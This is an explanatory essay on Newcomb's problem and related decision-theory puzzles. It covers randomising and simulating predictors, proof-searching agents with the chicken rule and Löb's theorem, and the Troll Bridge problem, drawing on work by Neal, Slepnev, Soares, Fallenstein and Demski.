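| When the predictor fills the box | p = 0 | p = 0.51 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
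| With probability p | $1,000 | $510,490 | $1,000,000 |
| Whenever p exceeds one half | $1,000 | $1,000,490 | $1,000,000 |
| Only if p is exactly 1 | $1,000 | $490 | $1,000,000 |

If the program one-boxes with probability p and the predictor fills the box with the same probability, the average payoff is 1,000 + 999,000p. This rises with p, so the best program never two-boxes. Neal credits this rule for filling the box to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and points out that a predictor using it may be right only half the time. A predictor follows the rule automatically if it runs the program once, with fresh random bits, and fills the box if that run one-boxes.

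The predictor fills the box whenever p exceeds one half, so it has to work out p itself, perhaps by reading the code. Under this rule, there is no best program. A program with p = 0.501 earns $1,000,499 on average, and lowering p toward one half earns slightly more, but at exactly one half the box is empty and the average drops to $500.

The last row is Nozick's stipulation, under which randomising always does worse than plain one-boxing. Neal finds the stipulation unmotivated and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone whose deliberations involve logarithms. But he also shows a problem that arises without it, in a case where half the participants one-box with probability 0.8, half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly. The predictor is right 80% of the time if it forecasts each group's more likely choice. But a participant who has settled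 on 0.8 can infer that her box is full whichever way her coin lands, so her final act gives her no evidence about the contents.

A predictor that runs the program several times learns more about p than it would from one run, but does not learn p exactly. Neal considers one that makes three runs with independent random bits and goes with the majority. The best p is about 0.99983, which earns eight cents more than the million, because a single two-boxing run doesn't change the prediction if the other two runs one-box. With a very large number of runs, the majority almost always one-boxes if p is above one half and two-boxes if p is below it, so the payoffs approach those in the middle row of the table.

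### Why Neal two-boxes against statistics

In a paper published in August 2026, Neal blames the long disagreement over Newcomb's problem on a failure to say how the predictor works. Someone with enough money and few scruples could build a statistical predictor today, and it could easily be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to conflict. Neal argues that CDT is right about this predictor. The agent's choice and the forecast are correlated because they share causes, as in Nozick's gene story, and the choice doesn't affect those causes.

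To illustrate this, he invents an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. It fills every opaque box if most of the population would one-box, and leaves them all empty otherwise. Participants learn that the population splits 80 to 20, but not which way. If a participant who thinks she is typical one-boxes, she should be 80% confident that most people do and that her box is full. Under EDT, she should therefore one-box. Yet every participant's opaque box has the same contents, so two-boxers always leave $1,000 richer than one-boxers, and the "Why ain'cha rich?" objection to two-boxing does not apply.

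In the standard problem, forecasts differ from person to person, and the common causes are harder to picture. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where the predictor might be using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. He thinks that if a participant knew exactly how her choice and the forecast were connected, she would see that she should take both boxes. Since this holds for every possible connection, she should also take both when she doesn't know which one is real.

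Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, rejects this kind of step in his reply to a similar argument by John Pollock, in which a genetic test would reveal what the predictor had put in the box. The agent's choice is evidence about the contents only until the test is done. Ahmed says that the choices before and after the test are therefore different problems, and that anyone who insists on the same answer to both is assuming that EDT is wrong. Neal's impersonal case doesn't refute that reply, but it shows that one-boxers have little to cite in their favor, since they never do better than two-boxers.

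His argument is less secure when the agents are programs, because the agents in a program's category can be copies of it. If the predictor's records include earlier runs of the same deterministic program on the same input, they predict its choice as well as a simulation would, and each of those runs helped to cause the forecast. Neal says it is unclear whether the right decision for an AI participant is the same as for a human being, or even whether two identical runs would amount to two conscious beings or one.

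### One-boxing because one may be the simulation

The other half of Neal's argument is that a predictor would have to simulate people's thoughts in detail to be right about them 99.99% of the time, because a choice can depend on whether a particular memory surfaces or a pencil breaks. Aaronson had made a similar argument in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), where he points out that a person could base the choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters. He therefore calls the prediction problem "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can solve it reliably must possess something like a second copy of you.

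Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. On that view the simulated participant is conscious and has no way of telling that it is a simulation. Let s be the agent's credence, or degree of belief, that it is the simulated one. If it is, then by one-boxing it causes the predictor to put a million dollars in the real box. If it is the real one, then by one-boxing it gives up $1,000. The causal advantage of one-boxing is therefore

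s × 1,000,000 − (1 − s) × 1,000

which is positive whenever s is greater than 1/1,001. Neal takes s to be one half, which makes the advantage $499,500. If both runs switch from two-boxing to one-boxing, the gains add up to $999,000, which is the whole difference between a million and a thousand.

The calculation is ordinary CDT. It treats the two runs as separate, so the agent in each run holds the other's choice fixed while evaluating its own, and neither influences the past. Neal had already made this argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), where he also used it against a popular defence of two-boxing. In that defence, a friend behind the opaque box can see inside, and would want you to take both boxes whatever he sees. Neal replies that if you are the simulation, there may be no friend there, and that a friend who was there and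 understood the situation would advise you to take only one.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend this reasoning to less accurate predictors, such as one that tosses a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation one-boxes. This predictor is right 75% of the time. An agent facing the boxes knows that it runs once on heads and twice on tails, but philosophers disagree about what it should conclude. "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at 1/2, so s is 1/4. "Thirders" count the runs, which makes tails twice as likely as heads, so s is 1/3. Both values are far above 1/1,001.

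The dispute matters only for very weak predictors. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent with probability e and otherwise fills the box at random, so that its accuracy is (1 + e)/2. For a thirder, s is e/(1 + e), which exceeds 1/1,001 when e is above 0.001, or equivalently when the accuracy is above 0.5005. EDT breaks even at exactly this accuracy, and a designer would start to prefer a one-boxing program there too. For a halfer, s is e/2, so the accuracy has to reach about 0.501.

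A forecast can also depend on the agent in more complicated ways. In one of the examples that Cooper and colleagues give, an agent who cooperates with probability p believes that her twin will cooperate with probability

1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This is the probability we would get if the twin ran three simulations of her, then copied the majority's choice with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. So the agent can reason as if she might be one of those simulations. Cooper and colleagues show that some version of this method works whenever the forecast varies smoothly with p. It can fail if the forecast jumps, and they show that in some such cases no reasonable assignment of credences makes CDT agree with the policy the agent would have chosen in advance. The predictor that fills the box whenever p exceeds one half has such a jump, so their methods do not cover it.

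### Predictors that prove, and agents that care only about themselves

Suppose the predictor reads the program's code and proves what it will do, without simulating it. A program that knows this can be certain that it is the real one, so s is 0 and CDT recommends two-boxing. The predictor can prove that too, so it leaves the box empty. This predictor may be just as accurate as one that simulates. Neal's claim that near-perfect prediction requires simulation is false of programs with short, readable code, though it may well be true of people.

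The same case is a problem for *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a LessWrong post by a mathematics student who arrived at the argument independently. The post claims that a reliable predictor is almost certainly a simulator, because an agent could make its choice unpredictable by basing it on any internal process the predictor failed to simulate. Like Aaronson's argument, this shows what is needed to predict an agent that might base its choice on anything, but a predictor with the source code can often see that the choice depends on very little.

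To save the argument, Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps the agent should treat anything sure to act exactly as it does as a copy of itself, whether or not anyone ran a simulation. An agent that accepted this would one-box against the prover. But it would have to take seriously the possibility that it is a step in someone's proof, which is much stranger than being a simulated person. It would also count the forecast as its own choice simply because the two must match, which comes close to the dependence that FDT relies on. However, Cooper and colleagues point out that on their approach the agent influences either its physical act or the prediction, depending on which one it is, whereas on theories like FDT it influences both at once.

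The argument also fails for an agent that cares only about itself. If such an agent is the simulation, it will cease to exist soon after choosing, and it does not care about the real participant's money. It therefore decides as if it were real, and CDT tells it to take both boxes. The simulation reasons the same way, so the real agent finds the box empty. Neal doubts that this degree of selfishness makes sense. People change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about the exact person they are now would have no reason to care about their own future either.

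According to the LessWrong post, concern for the real counterpart may be the argument's weak point, but a designer would want to build it in. She can do this easily by defining the program's payoff as the money that reaches her bank account, which gives the real and simulated runs the same goal. So a designer whose program will face a simulating predictor can safely install CDT, provided the program knows how the predictor works and can't tell which run it is. Against a predictor that uses proofs instead of simulation, the same program would earn her $1,000.

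### When the agent can simulate its predictor

So far the predictor has had at least as much computing power as the agent needs to make its choice. Now suppose the agent has more computing power than the predictor. It also has the predictor's source code and enough time to run it in full and see what the predictor put in the box. The LessWrong contributor cousin_it posed this problem, now usually called "agent simulates predictor", in *Example decision theory problem* in 2011.

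The agent runs the predictor and determines whether the box is full. Either way, taking both boxes yields another $1,000, so it takes both. The weaker predictor cannot run the agent, because that would mean running its own code and much more. But it can deduce from the agent's code that the agent will compute the forecast and then take both boxes, whatever the forecast is. So it forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty, and the agent gets only $1,000. A much simpler program that could not run the predictor and just returned "one-box" would have gotten $1 million.

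By the time the agent chooses, it knows that the opaque box is empty, so it correctly calculates that one-boxing would get it nothing. Switching from CDT to EDT doesn't help, because the agent's choice can't give it any further evidence about the box's contents. The agent also can't reason that it may be a simulation, because the predictor lacks the power to run one.

One of the posts collected on LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page is about whether the problem is fair. It seems fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard. The stronger agent would also get the million if its code committed it to one-boxing before it looked at the forecast and the predictor could verify this. It loses because it lets its choice depend on information it would have done better to ignore.

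### Doing the opposite of the forecast

An agent that can run its predictor can also make accurate prediction impossible by running the predictor on its own program and doing the opposite of the forecast. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, the program takes both boxes, and if it forecasts two-boxing, the program takes only the opaque box. Neither forecast can be correct, however sophisticated the predictor is. If the predictor tries to make its forecast by running the program, the program runs the predictor, which runs the program again, and neither finishes unless something stops the regress.

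This program is a poor way to make money. It gets $1,001,000 if the predictor forecasts one-boxing and nothing if the predictor forecasts two-boxing, so it will get nothing from a predictor that forecasts two-boxing for any program it can't analyse. But the program shows that no predictor can be right about every program that is able to run that predictor. A predictor's designer can avoid this problem by keeping its code secret, by giving it more computing time than the agent has, or by claiming accuracy only for a limited class of programs.

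If both boxes are transparent, an agent can do the opposite of the forecast without computing anything. Neal observes that nobody can correctly predict a participant who takes both boxes if they see the million and only the empty box if they don't. If the participant instead takes only the box with the million when they see it and both boxes when they don't, any forecast will be correct.

Some agents change their choice just by thinking about it. In Ahmed's "Newcomb insurance" problem, the agent chooses boxes for a prize of $100 and then bets on whether the predictor was right. With Ahmed's payoffs, an agent that plans both stages by CDT wants to make whichever choice it thinks the predictor didn't expect. But as it leans towards either choice, it becomes more confident that the predictor expected that choice, so it changes its mind. Neal argues that its final choice depends on when it happens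 to stop, and that even a predictor with 80% accuracy would need to simulate such an agent in full.

### Whether the problem says enough

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, conclude that Newcomb's problem has no single answer because it doesn't specify which game the agent is playing. Wolpert had earlier proved that any prediction algorithm must fail on at least one task, and the paper builds on the mathematics of that proof. Let y be the agent's choice and g the predictor's forecast. The probability of any combination of the two can be written in two ways:

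P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

One-boxers assume that the predictor's skill fixes P(g | y), the probability of each forecast given the choice, and that the agent is free to set P(y). If so, the agent should one-box. Two-boxers assume that the predictor sets P(g) and that the agent can choose with any probabilities it likes, whatever the forecast, in which case it should two-box. Wolpert and Benford prove that the agent and the predictor cannot both have the freedom that these assumptions give them.

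Suppose a program randomises, one-boxing with some probability strictly between 0 and 1, independently of the forecast. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability f, it is right with probability f when the program one-boxes and with probability 1 − f when it two-boxes. These probabilities add up to 1, so they can't both be above one half. A predictor that beats chance on both choices is therefore incompatible with an agent that is free to randomise in this way. Since the conflict arises at 51% accuracy as well as at 100%, Wolpert and Benford call the assumption of perfect prediction a red herring.

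They add that the mathematics does not require the forecast to come before the choice. On the one-boxer's reading, the predictor could just as well watch the agent choose and then fill the box. On the two-boxer's reading, the agent could choose first and hide its choice, leaving the predictor to guess.

Neal replies that the second reading discards the problem's defining feature, that the predictor has some skill. A two-boxer doesn't have to believe that the choice and the forecast are statistically independent. She can agree that they usually match, because CDT needs only the claim that the choice does not cause the forecast. This seems right as an account of CDT, and it means that Wolpert and Benford have not shown that two-boxers are playing a different game. Their proof still implies that a designer cannot assume both that her program tosses a coin the predictor can't foresee and that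 the predictor is 90% accurate about the resulting choice.

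## Programs that prove what follows from each action

If a predictor can find out what a program will do by proving theorems about its code, the program can try the same method on itself. Suppose it reads its own source code and a second program that describes the whole situation, including the predictor, and computes the payoff. For each action a, it searches for a proof of "if I return a, the payoff is u". It then returns the action with the highest proven payoff. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, described such an agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). He wanted one agent that would get a high payoff in many different worlds, without its author knowing in advance what those worlds looked like.

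### A world that calls the agent twice

In this framework, Newcomb's problem takes a few lines of code:

```
def world():
    visible = 1000

    # the predictor runs the agent and fills the opaque box
    if agent() == "one-box":
        opaque = 1000000
    else:
        opaque = 0

    # the agent makes its actual choice
    if agent() == "one-box":
        return opaque
    else:
        return opaque + visible
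```

The agent can't find its payoffs by running world(), because world() would run the agent, which would run world() again. It has to reason about the text instead. Assume that agent() returns "one-box". Then the first test puts a million in the opaque box, and the second test returns the contents of that box, so world() returns 1,000,000. Now assume that agent() returns "two-box". The first test leaves the box empty and world() returns 0 + 1,000. The agent now has two theorems:

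if agent() = one-box, then world() = 1,000,000

if agent() = two-box, then world() = 1,000

The agent compares the two payoffs and returns "one-box". When world() runs, it calls the agent twice. Both calls run the same search and return "one-box", so the payoff is a million.

Both proofs use only the fact that the same deterministic program, agent(), is called in two places. A follower of CDT would hold the first call's output fixed while varying the second's, but no valid proof can assign different outputs to two calls to the same program.

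The function world() takes no input, so it has only one value. In an ordinary control problem, the payoff is a function of some variable that the controller can set. Vladimir Nesov, who developed these ideas with Slepnev, discusses this oddity in *Controlling Constant Programs*. Nobody has written down how the payoff depends on the agent, so the agent has to infer it.

The predictor therefore doesn't need to contain the agent's own code. If it runs a different program, and the agent can prove that the two programs always return the same thing, the same two theorems follow. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, count this as an advantage of the approach. Anyone drawing a graph of logical dependence must first find every copy of the agent in the world, but an agent that searches for proofs finds these copies as a by-product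 of the search.

Soares and Fallenstein's version works through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it tries every action and returns the first one that provably leads to that outcome. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also prove facts about programs. In the prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the agent, the best outcome is 3. PA has no proof that cooperating or defecting leads to 3, because the copies always move alike. The next outcome is 2, and PA proves that cooperating leads to it, so the agent cooperates.

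The method can also handle a predictor that makes mistakes, provided the world program returns an average payoff. For the scanner that is right 90% of the time, world() would add 0.9 times the payoff after a correct forecast to 0.1 times the payoff after a wrong one. The agent would then prove that one-boxing yields 900,000 and two-boxing yields 101,000, the same figures the designer reached by causal reasoning.

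### Proofs that work because the agent does something else

In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. The agent returns only one action, so every "if" statement about the other actions is true. If it two-boxes, "if I one-box, I get nothing" and "if I one-box, I get a trillion dollars" are both true. Both are also provable, since a record of the agent's run is a proof that it two-boxes. A proof of the first statement is called spurious if it works only by showing that the agent doesn't one-box, even though the proof is valid.

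Soares and Fallenstein give a case where this goes wrong. A program can return High, Med or Low, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and its only instruction is to return Low. Their algorithm is used to find which action would have been best for this program. If the algorithm tries Med before High, it finds a proof that the program never returns Med, and therefore a proof that "if it returns Med, the payoff is 3". So it names Med as the best action.

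That algorithm judges another program whose action is already fixed. But even an agent that is still deciding, when nothing yet shows which action it will reject, could find a spurious proof against an action, reject the action for that reason, and thereby make the proof valid. Slepnev (2012) constructs such a case in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* and credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out the danger.

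The agent can take $5 or $10, and the world pays whatever it takes. A separate program, the proof finder, hands it a candidate proof. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it works out the answer by other means. Let X be this statement:

If the agent takes the $5, it gets 5, and if it does not take the $5, it gets at most 5.

The second half looks plainly false. The proof finder goes through all possible proofs until it finds one of X. If X is provable, the finder will find the proof, and the agent will check it and take the $5. The first half of X is then true because the agent gets 5, and the second half is true because the agent took the $5. So if X is provable, X is true, and this is also provable in PA.

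The last step uses a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1953. One might expect PA to be able to prove "if X is provable, then X" for every statement X, since that only amounts to trusting its own proofs. Löb showed that it can do so only when it can also prove X itself. The argument is short:

1. Suppose PA proves "if X is provable, then X".
2. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then X". Logicians have a standard method for building such self-referring sentences.
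3. If L is provable, then so is "if L is provable, then X". PA can also verify that L is provable, so X is provable, and by step 1 X is true.
4. Step 3 is a proof of "if L is provable, then X", which is L. So L is provable, and therefore X is too.

PA therefore proves X. The finder passes the proof to the agent, which takes the $5 and leaves the $10, even though PA has proved nothing false.

Slepnev shows how someone might build this proof finder by accident. Suppose the world program performs a long computation before it pays out the $10. A genuine proof that the $10 is better has to work through that computation, so it may be much longer than the spurious proof, which can skip it. A finder designed to save time by starting with whichever action seems to have shorter proofs may then find the spurious one first. If the computation ended by paying nothing, the agent might take the $5 for the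 same spurious reason, and that would happen to be the better choice.

The 2010 agent is partly protected from spurious proofs because it doesn't stop at the first proof. It collects every proof up to a maximum length and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. Once it has proved that taking the $10 pays 10, it will return only an action that provably pays at least 10. Since it takes that action, it gets that payoff, and spurious proofs of low payoffs do no harm. But this works only if the proof about the $10 fits within the limit. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, objects that the limit is a "magic constant", which nobody can work out from the world program alone. Without a limit, the agent would need another rule for when to stop, and it might stop at a spurious proof.

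### The oracle and the chicken rule

Slepnev and Nesov's solution in 2011 was to give the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program halts. To find out whether a statement has a proof, the agent asks whether a program that searches for one would ever stop. It no longer needs a length limit or an order of search. Let S be the proof system, such as PA. The agent follows three steps:

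1. If S proves for some action a that the agent does not return a, return a immediately.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff u such that S proves "if the agent returns a, the world returns u". If some action has no such payoff, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, which Slepnev calls playing chicken with the universe. The agent never has to act on this perverse-looking rule if S is sound, meaning that everything S proves is true. If S proved that the agent doesn't return a, the agent would return a, and S would have proved a falsehood. So a sound S never proves that the agent doesn't return a, which rules out spurious proofs.

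Two lemmas show that the agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Lemma 1: S proves that one-boxing yields 1,000,000 and that two-boxing yields 1,000. Both proofs come from the code of world() alone, as before.

Lemma 2: S proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose it also proved that one-boxing yields 42. The payoff can't be both 42 and 1,000,000, so S would prove that the agent doesn't one-box. By step 1 the agent would then one-box, which contradicts the soundness of S. The same argument works for two-boxing.

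Step 2 therefore finds exactly the two payoffs in Lemma 1, and step 3 returns "one-box". The same argument applies to the prisoner's dilemma between identical programs.

S cannot prove that the agent one-boxes. If it could, it would also prove that the agent does not two-box, and step 1 would make the agent two-box. Someone outside S who assumes that S is sound can easily prove that the agent one-boxes. Slepnev describes the world as still deterministic, but with its determinism just beyond the reach of the formal system. A predictor restricted to S also cannot prove that this agent one-boxes, so if it fills the opaque box only when it finds such a proof, it will never fill the box. The predictor in the code above avoids this by running the agent, though it then needs an oracle too.

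Readers of Slepnev's post suggested simpler ways to exclude spurious proofs, such as ignoring "if P, then Q" when the shortest way to prove it is to refute P. Slepnev replied that one can defeat such a test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. The agent's behaviour would then depend on intricate details of how it lists proofs.

Another suggestion was to imagine that the agent has a small chance of acting at random, so that no action is impossible. This works only if the randomness is correlated between the two calls to agent(). Suppose the agent normally two-boxes. If a single random event replaces both calls, an agent that one-boxes finds a million. If the calls are randomized independently, a random change in the second gives no information about the first, and one-boxing appears to earn almost nothing. Slepnev objected that the copies would need correlated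 randomness, which is unrealistic in cases like the prisoner's dilemma. Choosing the correlation also determines whether the forecast varies with the agent's choice.

### Decisions as sentences of arithmetic

In a set of slides, Slepnev, in *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, replaces the programs with sentences of arithmetic. He starts with someone offering the agent chocolate. Let A be true if the agent says yes, and U true if it gets the chocolate:

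U ↔ A

A ↔ PA proves (A → U)

The double arrow means that both sides are true or both are false. The first line makes A → U easy to prove, so A is true and the agent gets chocolate. If the first line is instead U ↔ not A, the agent gets chocolate only by refusing. In that case A is false as long as PA is consistent, so the agent gets chocolate again.

For Newcomb's problem, let A be true if the agent one-boxes, P if the predictor forecasts one-boxing, B1 if the agent gets the thousand, and B2 if it gets the million:

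P ↔ A

B1 ↔ not A

B2 ↔ P

Under the definition of A, the agent looks for an action that provably leads to the best outcome, then the next best, and so on. The best outcome is getting both prizes. A one-boxer never gets the thousand, so PA could prove that one-boxing leads to both prizes only by proving that the agent doesn't one-box. But the agent would then one-box, and PA would have proved something false. For a similar reason, PA can't prove that two-boxing leads to both prizes. The next best outcome is getting the million alone. PA proves that one-boxing leads to it, so the agent one-boxes.

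This version has no chicken rule, because going through the outcomes in order serves the same purpose. Soares and Fallenstein explain that if PA proved that the agent avoids some action, it would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. The agent would then have to return either that action, which would make PA wrong, or another action that provably leads to the best outcome. So spurious proofs can exist only if the agent gets the best outcome anyway.

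The modal version also makes the agent's behaviour computable. Modal logics add an operator such as "necessarily" to ordinary logic. In provability logic, the operator stands for provability in a theory of arithmetic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. Slepnev notes that the standard system, GL, gives the same answers as PA for these problems and is decidable, meaning that a program can always determine in finite time whether a statement is a theorem. So if a problem can be expressed in GL, an ordinary computer can work out what an agent with an impossible oracle would do, and researchers have written an evaluator that does this.

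A problem is provably fair if GL proves that any two agents that act alike get the same outcome. For every provably fair problem, adding some true axiom to PA makes the modal agent do as well as any agent could. This result is modest, because the axiom can simply list the outcome of each action.

No single version of the agent does best in every fair problem. For any modal decision theory, one can construct a problem that gives the second-best prize to agents that do what the theory would do in that problem, and the best prize to agents that do something else. The theory always gets the second-best prize, while some program with a single instruction gets the best. The problem is fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, but it is a weak criticism of the theory, because any other action the theory recommended would also have earned the second-best prize.

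A more serious difficulty arises when the predictor looks for a proof of the agent's action instead of running the agent. The theorem about added axioms doesn't cover such problems, because two agents that act alike may differ in what PA can prove about them. For at least one pair of these problems, no modal decision theory can do best on both.

### Where there is nothing useful to prove

Nobody can build the oracle, since Turing's result rules out a general test for halting. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they offer the algorithm as a definition of the best choice, not as a practical method. Slepnev also wants to know what the correct decision is, however much computation it takes to find, and says he isn't trying to build efficient AI. A program that runs must replace the oracle with a bounded search, and its builder has to choose the length limit because the problem doesn't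 specify one.

Even with the oracle, some actions in some worlds have no provable payoff. One reader proposed treating these actions as worth zero. Slepnev agreed that the agent could do this but was uncomfortable calling it optimal in such a world. These worlds often arise in games between different agents, where each agent's move may depend on what it can prove about the other, and PA may be too weak to determine either move.

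In the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev describes the model's limits. He calls games between identical programs with identical payoffs trivial. If the programs differ, he says, the known solutions work only because they favour one outcome in advance, as some programs that cooperate by proof do. If the payoffs differ too, "we have no foothold at all". He also says he and Nesov have no good account of an agent that can simulate its predictor.

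Uncertainty is another difficulty. The averaging used for the 90% scanner works when whoever writes the world program knows all the probabilities and can include them. Soares and Fallenstein want an agent that can maximise expected utility more generally. They see no settled way for such an agent to assign probabilities under the assumption that it returns an output it doesn't actually return, and they aren't sure a satisfactory general method exists.

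### Troll Bridge

So far, the agent has either found the right answer or found nothing. Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) describes a problem in which the agent proves something that seems clearly wrong. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

An agent can cross a bridge or take a worse route through a stream. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, which here means that it crosses while its proof system, PA, is inconsistent. The payoffs are:

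cross, and PA is consistent: +10

cross, and PA is inconsistent: −10

do not cross: 0

Almost every mathematician believes that PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe. But an agent that acts on the best payoff it can prove will not cross. PA reasons about it as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. By its code, the agent crosses only if PA also proves some better payoff for crossing.
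3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for the same act, so it is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. So if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10.

By Löb's theorem, PA then proves outright that crossing leads to −10. It also proves that not crossing leads to 0, so the agent goes through the stream.

The agent evaluates each action it won't take by looking at structures where its own logic is inconsistent. The axioms of PA hold for the ordinary whole numbers, but they also hold for structures that contain extra "numbers" beyond all the ordinary ones. In some of these structures, an extra number counts as the code of a proof that nobody could ever write down. PA proves that an action has a certain payoff only if this is true in every structure where the axioms hold. In the ordinary numbers, the agent takes one action.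 It takes the others only in structures that contain a supposed proof that it won't, because the chicken rule then makes it take them. Evaluating actions this way usually makes no difference, because few payoffs depend on whether arithmetic is consistent, but the troll's payoffs do.

In this version, Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode and to its reasoning as though crossing could make PA inconsistent. He doesn't object to its refusal to cross, since an agent that acts only on proof can't prove that PA is consistent and so has no proof that the bridge is safe.

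Demski compares the case to the lesion that causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. Inconsistency corresponds to the lesion, since it would both lead the agent to cross and cause the explosion. Someone who gives up smoking because it would be a sign of the lesion makes much the same mistake as the agent that stays off the bridge. He concludes that searching for proofs is essentially a form of EDT, because the agent assumes an action in the same way it would accept a new observation.

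The agent also fails when it can weigh risks. Suppose it assigns probabilities to statements and never gives a positive probability to anything that logic refutes. It crosses if its probability of crossing is zero, which is a chicken rule for probabilities, and it stays off the bridge if its probability of not crossing is zero. Otherwise it picks the act with the higher expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. A Löbian proof again makes the agent certain that crossing yields −10. If the −10 is changed to −0.000001, the agent still doesn't cross, because it is certain of the explosion, although even a 1% chance of +10 would then be enough to justify crossing.

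Demski also claims, without giving the proof, that an agent that learns the probabilities of mathematical statements could cross safely many times and then stop when it discovers the argument. A simple trial-and-error learner that does no logical reasoning can avoid this problem, because if it initially expects the crossing to go well, it crosses, gets +10 and keeps crossing.

Eisenstat first presented the case without a bridge, in *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*. Scott Garrabrant had conjectured that genuine consequences of an action have much shorter proofs than spurious ones, which would have let agents tell them apart. In Eisenstat's problem, the first action pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while the second pays 5. The agent takes the first action only if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that doing so pays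 10. Contrary to the conjecture, there is then a short proof of the spurious consequence that the first action pays 0, and every proof that it pays 10 is long. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed another measure based on proof length, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too.

### Replies to Troll Bridge

Some readers thought the agent was being sensible. One argued that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so has proved that its logic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system like PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, so the bridge blows up. A commenter on *Pitfalls with proofs*, which retells the case, also connects it with Gödel's theorem. This is a good defence of the agent that acts only on proof, but it doesn't help the probabilistic agent, which doesn't need a proof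 of safety before it takes a risk.

Demski used a chess example to try to show what was wrong with the reasoning. A player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players do that, that a poor player would bungle the next few moves, and that she should therefore keep her queen safe. When a commenter pressed him, Demski conceded that a dumb-looking move can be good evidence of mistakes to come. He still thought it absurd to call a move dumb only because of the mistakes that would follow, and then to expect those mistakes only because the move is dumb. The probabilistic agent seems to reason in this circular way, since it has no prior reason to think that crossing is a mistake.

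Another commenter argued that an observer who knows the code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should conclude that the agent's logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion, but that the agent shouldn't use the same inference to decide whether to step onto it. Causalists say something similar about Newcomb's problem: an observer can infer from the choice what is in the box, but that inference gives the agent no reason to one-box. The commenter's argument leaves open which inferences the agent may use, since the proof that one-boxing pays a million is also an inference from the agent's action.

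Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the original proof fails if the agent's code has a different default action. Demski replied that the troll can change its rule to match the new code, and that it would be worrying anyway if whether an agent acts sensibly depended on such a detail.

Dropping the chicken rule would avoid Troll Bridge, since every version of the problem depends on some form of the rule, but it would also expose the agent to ordinary spurious proofs, which Demski considers much more common. He thinks that a replacement might require a full account of logical counterfactuals, or that Troll Bridge may be too hard. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the related problem of how agents can keep their properties over time. Löb's theorem created serious obstacles for earlier work on agents that must prove that their actions meet some standard, so the paper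 turns to agents that maximise expected utility.

Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, suggests letting an agent's expectations about its actions differ from what it can prove about them. These expectations would be subjective, like probabilities, and would have to satisfy only a few rules. One rule is that if the agent expects B to lead to A and then does B, A must follow, so experience can refute a bad expectation. Such an agent could expect +10 from crossing even if it had proved that the payoff would be −10. It would then cross, so the Löbian argument would fail at the step where the agent is supposed to refuse.

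That rule alone would also permit an agent to two-box in Newcomb's problem. Demski therefore wants further rules that make the agent's expectations match its conditional probabilities in real situations but let the two differ in hypothetical ones like Troll Bridge. He had not yet constructed such a theory.

### The dependence that the author writes in

For a proof-searching program, the payoff depends on the action if the proof system proves different payoffs for different actions. This definition doesn't refer to causes or evidence, and it treats the predictor like any other part of the world program. It also distinguishes the predictor from Nozick's gene. If the world program determines the gene without calling the agent, the agent can prove that both careers carry the same risk of disease, so it chooses the one it prefers. Likewise, if the predictor only reads the maker's name on the case,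 the agent can prove that two-boxing pays $1,000 more, so it two-boxes.

The agent's programmer doesn't have to decide in advance which of these situations it will face, but whoever writes the world program has to describe the situation exactly. This is straightforward for a predictor that runs the agent's code. If the predictor works from a page of notes and is right 90% of the time, the writer could model the forecast as a copy of the agent's output with occasional errors, or as a fixed record that happens to match it. The agent will one-box in the first world and two-box in the second. A full description of the notes and how the predictor uses them would settle which model is right, but neither the 90% figure nor the proof search provides that description.

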